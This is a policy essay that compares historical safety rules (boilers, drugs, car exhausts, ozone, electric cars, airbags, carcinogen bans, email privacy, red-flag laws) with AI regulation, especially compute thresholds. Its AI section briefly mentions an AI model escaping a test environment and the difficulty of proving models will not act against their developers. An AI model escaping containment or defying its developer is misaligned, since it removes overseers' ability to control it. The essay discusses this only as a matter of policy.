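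Ingham had more success with scientists. He agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, which expected them to cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal money for private research. The Institute's team watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up boilers in a quarry. They found that water did not break down into explosive gas, and that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure. They also found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, which western boatmen had not believed.

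In its 1836 report, the Institute recommended inspections and minimum standards. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House acted only after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed at least 150 people. Someone who favours waiting could fairly cite this part of the history, because the research came before the law.

The 1838 law was weak. It required two boiler inspections a year but didn't specify what inspectors should check, and the owner paid the inspector $5. A court could treat an explosion as evidence of negligence, but victims rarely sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. The Waterways Journal counts at least 70 explosions and more than 600 deaths on American vessels between 1841 and 1848.

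The U.S. Congress had ordered boiler inspections without knowing how to inspect a boiler, so in 1843 it told the navy secretary to appoint three experts to run experiments. They were to report whether water pressure was the best way to test a boiler, and what limit on steam pressure the law should set. The gaps in the first law became research questions, which is the clearest sign in the boiler case that a rule can prompt the science it needs.

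A second law, passed in 1852, addressed both questions. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They also licensed engineers, and a passenger steamboat that failed to comply could not get the papers it needed to operate. Mashaw's *Administration and “The Democracy”* (2008) describes a board with broad power to make rules using the best scientific understanding available.

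Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, measured the effect of both laws. They divided the number of explosions on western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew had travelled. The 1838 law made no detectable difference. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 averaged about 63 percent below the earlier trend.

That comparison matters because boats were becoming safer before either law, probably thanks to many small improvements in machinery and practice. Better pumps and gauges also spread just before the second law, so a simple before-and-after count would have attributed their effects to the 1852 law. The estimate still rests on only eight years of data after the law, and some other change around 1852 might explain part of the drop. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more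 for safety than its rules. Steamboats also remained dangerous after the law. In 1865 an explosion and fire on the Sultana killed more than 1,500 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

Langlois and his co-authors credit the pressure test in particular, which a boiler could pass no matter how its maker had built it. The Treasury also promoted a specific device, the Evans safety guard, which came from the Franklin Institute's research. By 1855 hundreds of boats had one, but it apparently worked badly, and the engineers' resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

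### Medicines

Before 1962 an American drug company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but usually not that it worked. The drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Thalidomide, a sedative that some women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. The FDA had not approved it, because its reviewer Frances Kelsey found the company's evidence insufficient.

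Congress responded in October 1962 with a law that required companies to provide substantial evidence from "adequate and well controlled" studies that a drug was effective. It also required the FDA to approve each drug before it went on sale. The effectiveness requirement only partly addressed the thalidomide disaster, which was about safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and the scandal gave his bill the support it needed.

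The method for testing drugs already existed, but its use was not yet routine. Austin Bradford Hill had shown how to run a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that many companies set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time after the law. By 1970 the FDA required randomised trials in applications for new drugs, according to Taylor & Francis.

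The law also let the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. About 4,000 were still on the market. From 1966 to 1969, 30 panels of six experts each reviewed the evidence companies submitted on some 16,000 approved uses. They rated only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The agency spent another 15 years gathering data, designing trials and fighting companies in court. It judged about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective.

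This is the clearest case of a rule leading to the science it needed. People had taken some of these drugs for more than twenty years without anyone establishing whether they worked, and nothing suggests that the companies would soon have checked without the rule.

But the law probably also left some patients without a good drug, because a company never developed it or released it late. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, reports that the average number of new drugs a year fell from 40 before the law to 16 afterwards, while a statistical model had predicted 41 without the law. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but even if a third of the earlier 40 were ineffective, about 27 a year did work, which is still well above 16. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of figures may not count the same products and the law may not explain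 the whole decline.

### Car exhausts

By 1970 the link between car exhaust and smog was well established, but people did not yet know how to fix the problem. That year Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. This was a technology-forcing rule, which sets a target that no existing technology meets so that industry has to develop one. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, a trade body for companies that make emission controls, confirms that lawmakers knew the technology did not exist yet.

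Carmakers called the targets in the 1970 Clean Air Act impossible. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (Cry Wolf Project, *Clean Air Act of 1970*).

The car industry was partly to blame for its own ignorance in 1970, however. By the late 1950s Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases, but the carmakers did not adopt it. Resilience recounts that the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and that the case ended in a settlement.

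The EPA postponed the standards for a year after hearings in 1973, as the Act allowed. Congress extended the deadlines again in 1977 and adjusted the standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, with an improved converter that dealt with all three pollutants, according to the EPA.

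The carmakers had some grounds for objecting to the deadlines, which Congress delayed by about six years, but they were wrong that the targets would shut down the industry. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970. Half a century of later rules contributed to that improvement, so the 1970 Act accounts for only part of it.

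### The ozone layer

In the early 1970s the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could drift up and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was far larger than existing models could explain, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Some scientists suspected unusual winds or solar activity instead of CFCs.

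In 1986 a spokesman for DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, said there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation" (quoted in *This Day in History*). Governments nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The treaty originally required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 1998, according to ACHR News' *The 1990s the decade of refrigerant chaos*. It let each country decide how to meet its target and scheduled regular reviews by scientific and technical experts.

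Evidence of what caused the ozone hole came within weeks. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that an Antarctic expedition ended in October with findings that chlorine chemicals were the main cause, and that a scientific conference confirmed those findings in November. In March 1988 a panel reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont's chairman had refused that month to stop making CFCs, but about three weeks later the company announced that it would phase them out.

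The treaty did not produce that evidence, because the expedition was already under way when governments signed. Governments also had more than a decade of research on CFCs to draw on, although scientists were still puzzled by the hole. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a much better example of planned revision than of acting in ignorance, which people sometimes overstate. The first expert reports appeared in 1989, and in 1990 governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, a date they later brought forward.

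The phase-out was also easier than officials had feared. According to the EPA, the U.S. phase-out finished four to six years early for the most harmful substances and cost 30 percent less than forecast in 1990. Silicon Canals reports that countries have now eliminated nearly 99 percent of the banned substances, a figure from a UN-backed assessment, and that ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies continue.

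### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) again tried to force carmakers to develop a new technology. According to *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (Collantes, 2006), cars without harmful emissions had to make up 2 percent of large carmakers' sales in the state from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. CARB would review progress every two years.

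CARB abandoned the 2 percent target before 1998. In 2001 it kept the mandate but reduced it, requiring the industry to supply between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission cars from 2003, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). The original plan could have put as many as 150,000 on the road by then, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022).

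The article blames industry opposition and officials who lacked the resolve to resist it. Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) stresses that regulators had expected batteries to improve and get cheaper quickly. Opposition probably sped up the retreat, but it can't fully explain it, because carmakers also fought the 1970 standards and eventually met most of them.

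Batteries are the better explanation. A catalytic converter is a part added to a car that people already want, and most drivers never think about it. An electric car of the 1990s cost more than a gasoline car and had a much shorter range, and no regulator could order people to buy one.

PPIC, a Californian research institute, found that California's mandate had helped to put thousands of extremely clean vehicles on the road by 2007, though by very different means than its creators had intended. Electric cars became practical later, with lithium-ion batteries that manufacturers had first developed for portable electronics. The mandate gave makers of electric cars extra income, but it had not produced the battery it depended on by its deadlines.

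### Why companies went looking for answers

The Treasury paid for the boiler experiments, whereas after 1962 drug companies paid for their own trials because they could not sell their drugs without them. Company funding costs taxpayers less, but it leaves the company in charge of the test, so it works only if officials can check the design and the data.

Under the drug law, manufacturers also lost potential sales when nobody knew whether a new drug worked, because it stayed off the market. Kehoe's rule had the opposite effect, since leaded petrol stayed on sale for as long as nobody could prove harm. The 1838 boiler law shows that writing a penalty into law is not enough. Owners who could not pay damages had little to fear from a presumption of negligence, but losing the right to carry passengers threatened their business.

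A rule can also create customers for safety equipment. The 1852 law required boats to carry a steam gauge, and inventors took out about 30 American patents for steam gauges between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before. The Clean Air Act likewise created a market for catalytic converters. Converter suppliers have good reason to show that a target is feasible and carmakers have good reason to say it isn't, and regulators can learn from hearing both. Later versions of California's mandate let carmakers that fell short buy credits from those with a surplus. Tesla has earned more than $500 million from selling these credits since 2009, according to Capital & Main.

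### The rules nobody remembers

The success rate of technology-forcing rules can't be calculated because no complete list of them exists. Four successes and one failure don't mean that such rules work 80 percent of the time, because people remember the catalytic converter, which worked, and forget rules that regulators quietly dropped.

The sources also have a stake in the debate. The EPA and the FDA describe their own achievements, and the FDA's critics count the drugs that never reached the market more carefully than the useless ones that disappeared from it. The boiler study and the critics' model of new drugs at least compare actual outcomes with an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

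The technical path also looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Houdry had built a converter before Congress acted in 1970, but that alone does not explain why Congress succeeded. California also had a prototype to look to, because General Motors had shown the public a working electric car, the Impact, in January 1990, months before the state acted. Even with a working prototype, a company may not be able to make the product cheaply enough, and customers may not want it.

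### How AI rules compare

The successful rules had a target that outsiders could measure, a plausible technical path to it, and some way to revise the rule as people learned more. Some rules fit this pattern only loosely. The drug law, for example, had no timetable for revision, though the FDA could raise its standard for trials.

| Rule | Measurable target | Technical path at the time | Revision |
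|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers, 1852 | Survive a set test pressure | Stronger boilers and safety valves | A board could make new rules |
| Medicines, 1962 | Effectiveness in controlled trials | Randomised trials, already in use | FDA could raise its standard |
| Car exhausts, 1970 | 90 percent cuts | A rudimentary converter | A possible one-year delay, then new laws |
| CFCs, 1987 | 50 percent cut by 1998 | Substitutes in development | Scheduled expert reviews |
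| Electric cars, 1990 | 2, 5 and 10 percent of sales | Prototypes with costly, short-range batteries | Reviews every two years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None for how dangerous a model may be | Varies with the risk | Commission must update the compute threshold |
| California's SB 53 | None, since companies set their own | Varies with the risk | A state department recommends changes |

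California's electric car mandate had a clear target and regular reviews but still fell short, so these features don't guarantee success. The reviews did limit the damage, because they let the California Air Resources Board relax the mandate before carmakers had to build cars that few people would buy.

AI rules are strongest in their provision for revision, although revisions may come too slowly. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in less than three years, which was quick for a treaty, but OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months.

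The biggest difference between AI rules and earlier safety rules is that AI rules lack a measurable safety target. An inspector can test a car's exhaust with a probe, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon. The EU's compute threshold is precise, but it determines which companies have extra duties, not how safe their models must be. Regulators can also check whether a company meets a deadline for reporting incidents, but the company can meet it without making anything safer.

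Boiler inspectors could also count explosions to see whether their rules worked. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened can't do that, so the target has to be based on more frequent events, such as near misses or failed tests.

Some dangers have clearer technical solutions than others. After OpenAI's nine-day delay over Hugging Face, a law could require developers to detect an escape from a test environment within a day, and an auditor could test compliance by staging an escape. Developers would be improving a method that security teams already use to monitor networks for intruders.

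Proving that a highly capable model will never act against its developer's instructions is closer to the battery problem of 1990, except that researchers don't yet have even a convincing prototype. If a law required such proof by a fixed date, lawmakers would probably have to choose between banning the models and relaxing the requirement, as California did.

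## Early rules that fixed mistaken assumptions in law

California's air regulator was able to relax its electric car mandate, but other early rules proved much harder to correct. Those rules are the best historical evidence for caution about AI law. In four well-known cases, lawmakers or regulators relied on an assumption that was wrong from the start or later became wrong, and the rule stayed in force anyway.

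### Airbags for an average man

In 1984 the US government ordered carmakers to protect people in the front seats automatically, with either an airbag or a belt that fastened itself. In the required test, a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour while instruments in a dummy the size of an average man measured the forces on it. Cars with airbags also had to pass with the dummy unbelted. The unbelted test was realistic at the time, because only 14 percent of drivers buckled up in 1983, according to *Special Crash Investigations*, a review by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety.

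An unbelted man keeps moving forward when the car stops, so an airbag has to fill very quickly to catch him. It strikes hardest as it begins to inflate, and the blow can kill anyone right next to the cover. The people most likely to be that close were babies in rear-facing seats, unbelted children thrown forward by braking, and short drivers. The crash tests represented none of them, and still specified only average-sized male dummies 14 years after the rule, according to a proposal in the Federal Register (1998), the government's official journal.

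Carmakers and officials had long known about the danger. Orlando Weekly reports that the manual for some early airbag cars told parents never to let small children ride in front. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the government discussed the risk in 1977, and by 1981 a research contractor had built and tested two-stage inflators to avoid hurting children who were out of position. In 1984 officials cited the lack of experience with such remedies as one reason not to require airbags.

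In 1987, Ford asked for more time to provide automatic protection for front-seat passengers, partly because airbags might injure standing children. It expected to solve that problem if it got the delay. NHTSA agreed, and cars with a driver airbag needed no automatic protection for the passenger until September 1993. NHTSA never added a test to show whether engineers had solved the problem, and passenger airbags went on to kill children.

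In 1991, Congress made airbags compulsory starting with cars of the 1998 model year. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. By mid-November 1996, it had identified 31 children, 19 drivers and one adult passenger killed by airbags. It estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, but only 164 of them were passengers. Airbags had therefore killed about one passenger for every five they saved.

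After that the correction was fairly quick. In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use an easier sled test so that they could soon install less forceful airbags. In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had an airbag death rate 66 percent lower than that of 1996 and 1997 models. Part of the drop came from parents moving many small children to the back seat.

A rule issued in 2000 added crash-test dummies representing a small woman, young children of two sizes and an infant. All new light vehicles had to comply by September 2007. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) reports 284 confirmed deaths from frontal air bags by the start of 2008, including those of 180 children.

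NHTSA introduced the sled test partly because recertifying gentler airbags with the old barrier test would have taken longer, which suggests that the barrier test was an obstacle. Carmakers share the blame, because the rules had always left them free to design gentler airbags, as NHTSA points out.

Even so, NHTSA estimates that airbags saved 27,022 lives between 1987 and mid-2008, or about 95 for each confirmed airbag death. Some of these lives would have been saved without regulation, since some carmakers fitted airbags before they had to. The benefits and the harm also fell on different people. Of the people saved by March 2000, 85 percent were drivers and 72 percent wore no belt, while most of those killed by airbags were children in crashes they would probably have survived otherwise. Including a child dummy in the 1984 test would have protected these children better than a further delay.

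### Zero tolerance for carcinogens

In 1958 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The rule, known as the Delaney Clause after Representative James Delaney of New York, was reasonable because scientists could not then say what dose of a carcinogen was safe.

The clause works well only if the traces chemists can detect are large enough to matter and if effects in animals are a good guide to effects in people. The first assumption weakened as instruments improved. By the 1980s chemists could detect some substances at parts per billion, so a rule against any amount covered traces that nobody could have found in 1958.

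The second assumption was wrong for saccharin. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin, and the FDA proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and the public objected loudly. Congress suspended the ban before it took effect and required a warning label instead.

Later research traced the tumours to a process in rats that doesn't appear to occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The mistake did limited damage because Congress made an exception. The FDA banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, and Congress never made an exception for it, although a 1985 National Academy of Sciences review found that the evidence didn't show it caused cancer by itself.

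The clause did more harm with pesticides. It applied to residues that became concentrated in processed food, and in 1987 another National Academy committee described the result as a paradox. The clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones. The EPA tried to ignore negligible risks, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute's wording did not allow this.

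Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, 38 years after it passed the law. The new standard was a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, usually with an extra safety margin for children. The correction tightened some protections and loosened others.

Additives are still subject to zero tolerance. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. The clause may also have kept some real carcinogens out of food, but nobody knows how many.

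### Email older than 180 days

In 1986 storage was expensive, and email providers usually held a message only until the recipient downloaded it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, passed that year, required investigators to get a warrant for messages a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older messages they could use a subpoena or a court order that was easier to get than a warrant, on the theory that the owner had abandoned the messages.

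That theory was out of date by 2004, when Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage and encouraged people to keep everything. The law now gave the weakest protection to messages people had deliberately saved.

In 2010, a federal appeals court covering four states corrected part of the problem. Investigators had obtained, without a warrant, about 27,000 emails belonging to Steven Warshak, who ran a food supplement business. The court ruled that the Constitution required a warrant, regardless of how old the emails were. But it still let prosecutors use them against Warshak, because the agents had relied in good faith on the outdated Act.

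The large email providers then began to demand warrants nationwide. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for the 180-day line, and in 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to remove it. The Senate never passed the bill. One obstacle was the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can't obtain criminal warrants and wanted another way to get email from providers.

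Even with this flaw, the Act was probably better for people than no law. In 1986 it was unclear whether the Constitution protected email held by a provider, and the Act protected new messages immediately. Congress needed a way to change the number, and waiting for the technology to settle could have left all email exposed for years.

### The red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a steam engine on a public road, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It limited speed to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament assumed these engines would be heavy traction engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses. That assumption was already partly wrong, because Thomas Rickett had built a few light steam carriages, which the law also covered.

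Parliament dropped the national requirement for a red flag in 1878, about seven years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car, although people often blame the flag for Britain's late start in making cars. Someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead of the vehicle. In 1896, within about two years of the first petrol cars appearing on British roads, Parliament dropped that rule for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour.

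The correction was therefore slow for steam carriages and fairly quick for petrol cars. The Act may have discouraged inventors from improving light steam vehicles for three decades, but nobody can measure the value of vehicles that were never built.

### Why some mistakes lasted longer

| Rule | Assumption | When the problem was clear | Correction | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag test, 1984 | An airbag that suits an unbelted average man is safe for others | Risk discussed in 1977, first child's death confirmed in 1993 | New test in 1997, new dummies from 2003 models | Mostly children and drivers close to the airbag |
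| Delaney Clause, 1958 | Any dose of an animal carcinogen is too dangerous | By the 1980s | Exception for saccharin in 1977, pesticides in 1996, none for other additives | Consumers, farmers and makers of safer pesticides |
| Email privacy, 1986 | People have abandoned old messages | By 2004 | Partial, by a court in 2010 | People whose saved email investigators could read |
| Locomotive Act, 1865 | Road engines are heavy and slow | Partly false in 1865 | 1878 and 1896 | Makers and users of light vehicles |

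Officials could correct the airbag test fastest because it was in a regulation. NHTSA announced its plan in November 1996 and changed the test four months later. The Delaney Clause and the 180-day line for email were in statutes, so the agencies that saw the problems could not fix them. The House voted unanimously to change the email rule, but the change did not become law.

The power to change a rule doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. NHTSA could have added a child dummy years before it did, and it acted only after investigators had traced dozens of deaths to airbags. Few regulators check their own predictions, either. In *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002) checked the predictions for airbags and found that the 1984 model of airbag benefits became invalid when they put in values from 1997.

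The harms of a mistaken rule may last longest when nobody can see them. An investigator can examine a crash, but nobody can measure the benefits lost when a steam carriage is never built or a safer pesticide never reaches the market. Critics of AI regulation have a fair point that if a rule discouraged a useful model, no victim would complain, and legislators might never learn of the mistake.

### Compute thresholds as a live case

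The compute threshold is the best candidate for a mistaken assumption fixed in AI law. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 operations, while the main American texts, including President Biden's 2023 executive order, use 10^26. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in a September 2024 statement that there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers". The tenfold gap supports their criticism, since European and American officials had access to much the same research.

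The computing power used in a training run is a proxy for danger, much as the average man was a proxy for everyone in the front seat in crash tests. Bommasani and colleagues explain in the California Report why it became popular anyway. Developers can estimate it before training, so they know early whether they will have to comply. There are also accepted ways to calculate it, and the company that runs the data centre may be able to confirm it.

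But it predicts danger poorly, for reasons that have become more important since lawmakers chose the numbers:

- **Better algorithms.** Developers need less computing to reach the same level of ability. If the amount fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^25 operations when a law passed would take only about 10^24 two years later.
- **Computing after training.** Developers now also improve results by letting a model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.
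- **Learning from other models.** A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation, or on other artificial data. It is hard to say how much of the computing behind that data should count.
- **Different kinds of model.** Text, image and biological models need very different amounts of computing. Biden's order recognised this with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
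- **Use.** A model that millions of people rely on can do more harm than an equally large one that stays in a laboratory.

A fixed threshold can therefore become both too broad and too narrow. As companies spend more on training, it covers more models that are ordinary for their time. As methods improve, it also misses smaller models that are as capable as those lawmakers originally worried about.

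The alternatives also have problems. A threshold based on company size could miss a small but influential developer, and Bommasani and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Test results are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they aren't available until the model exists, and experts may dispute the test. The number of users is better evidence of a model's effect on society, but it is known only after release. The measures that track danger best generally come too late for a duty that must apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft.

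The California Report recommends that computing power, if used at all, serve as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. The EU's AI Act partly works this way. Besides training compute, the Commission can consider a model's test results, energy use and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the compute threshold. Legislators who adopted the threshold without these other criteria and the panel would copy the least reliable part of the European law.

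Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds by arguing that errors do little harm when a rule sets procedural requirements. If a law required developers to register any model above a certain size, a badly chosen threshold would sometimes make a company do unnecessary paperwork, a harm they consider negligible compared with the risks of AI. They want bans on certain uses of a model to rest on careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time.

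The argument is convincing about companies that a rule covers by mistake, but it leaves out dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A regulator might assume that an unregistered model is harmless, which is the false security Newsom warned about when he vetoed SB 1047. The argument is also weaker when crossing the threshold triggers more than paperwork. In the EU, a developer above the threshold must reduce its model's risks as well as document them.

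A wrong compute threshold is still less dangerous than the wrong airbag test was. The airbag test influenced how carmakers built every airbag, while a compute threshold only determines which developers have extra duties. Some developers may keep a model just under the threshold, but the law gives them no reason to make it more dangerous. An AI law would be more like the airbag test if it made release depend on passing one safety test, because developers would then design their models to pass it.

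### Ways to revise a rule

An early rule is a better bet when lawmakers can undo it cheaply, as in the model of acting early or waiting. The compute thresholds differ widely in how easy they are to change:

| Text | Threshold | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | The commerce secretary, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or the member states |
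| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million | A state agency for the computing figure, from 2027 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The legislature, with advice from a state department |

Of these, SB 53 most resembles the email law, because only the legislature can change the number. California could allow faster changes and still keep the department's power in check by letting it adjust the number within limits the legislature sets.

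Letting an agency update the rule has the best record in these cases, though the evidence is thin. NHTSA's quick change in 1997 shows that an agency can correct a test without waiting for Congress, but its long inaction before then suggests that it may need prompting. The law could require the agency to explain publicly, every year or two, why it has kept the number.

**Expiry dates**, also called sunset clauses, force lawmakers to vote on whether to keep a rule, but don't force them to examine the evidence. Congress put an expiry date on its suspension of the saccharin ban, then repeatedly extended the suspension. NHTSA planned to end the sled test option in September 2001 because it expected better airbags by then, but in 1998 Congress extended the option until the agency issued a new rule.

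American states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which set dates for agencies to end unless legislators renewed them, and more than thirty states followed within a few years. Some states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. This is weak evidence about how well expiry dates correct technical mistakes, since most of these laws concerned whole agencies, but it suggests that reviews need staff and money as well as a date.

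Compulsory reviews keep a rule in force while officials reconsider it, so protection does not lapse because a legislature is busy. But officials can miss the deadline. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. After setting an ozone limit in 1979, the agency did not complete its next review until 1993, and then only after a lawsuit. The deadline still helped by giving the people who sued a legal basis for their case.

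The most useful idea from the airbag case is to set a number provisionally. In 2000, NHTSA had to choose the top speed for its new crash test with unbelted dummies. Carmakers and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 miles per hour, while several safety and consumer groups wanted 30. The agency chose 25 but called this an interim decision, admitted that it could not rule out weaker protection in high-speed crashes, and planned to collect data for several years before settling on a final speed.

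A legislature could treat a compute threshold the same way. It would publish the number as provisional and say what evidence would change it. It would also fund tests on a sample of models just below the threshold, because a regulator that tested only the models above it would never find the dangerous ones below.
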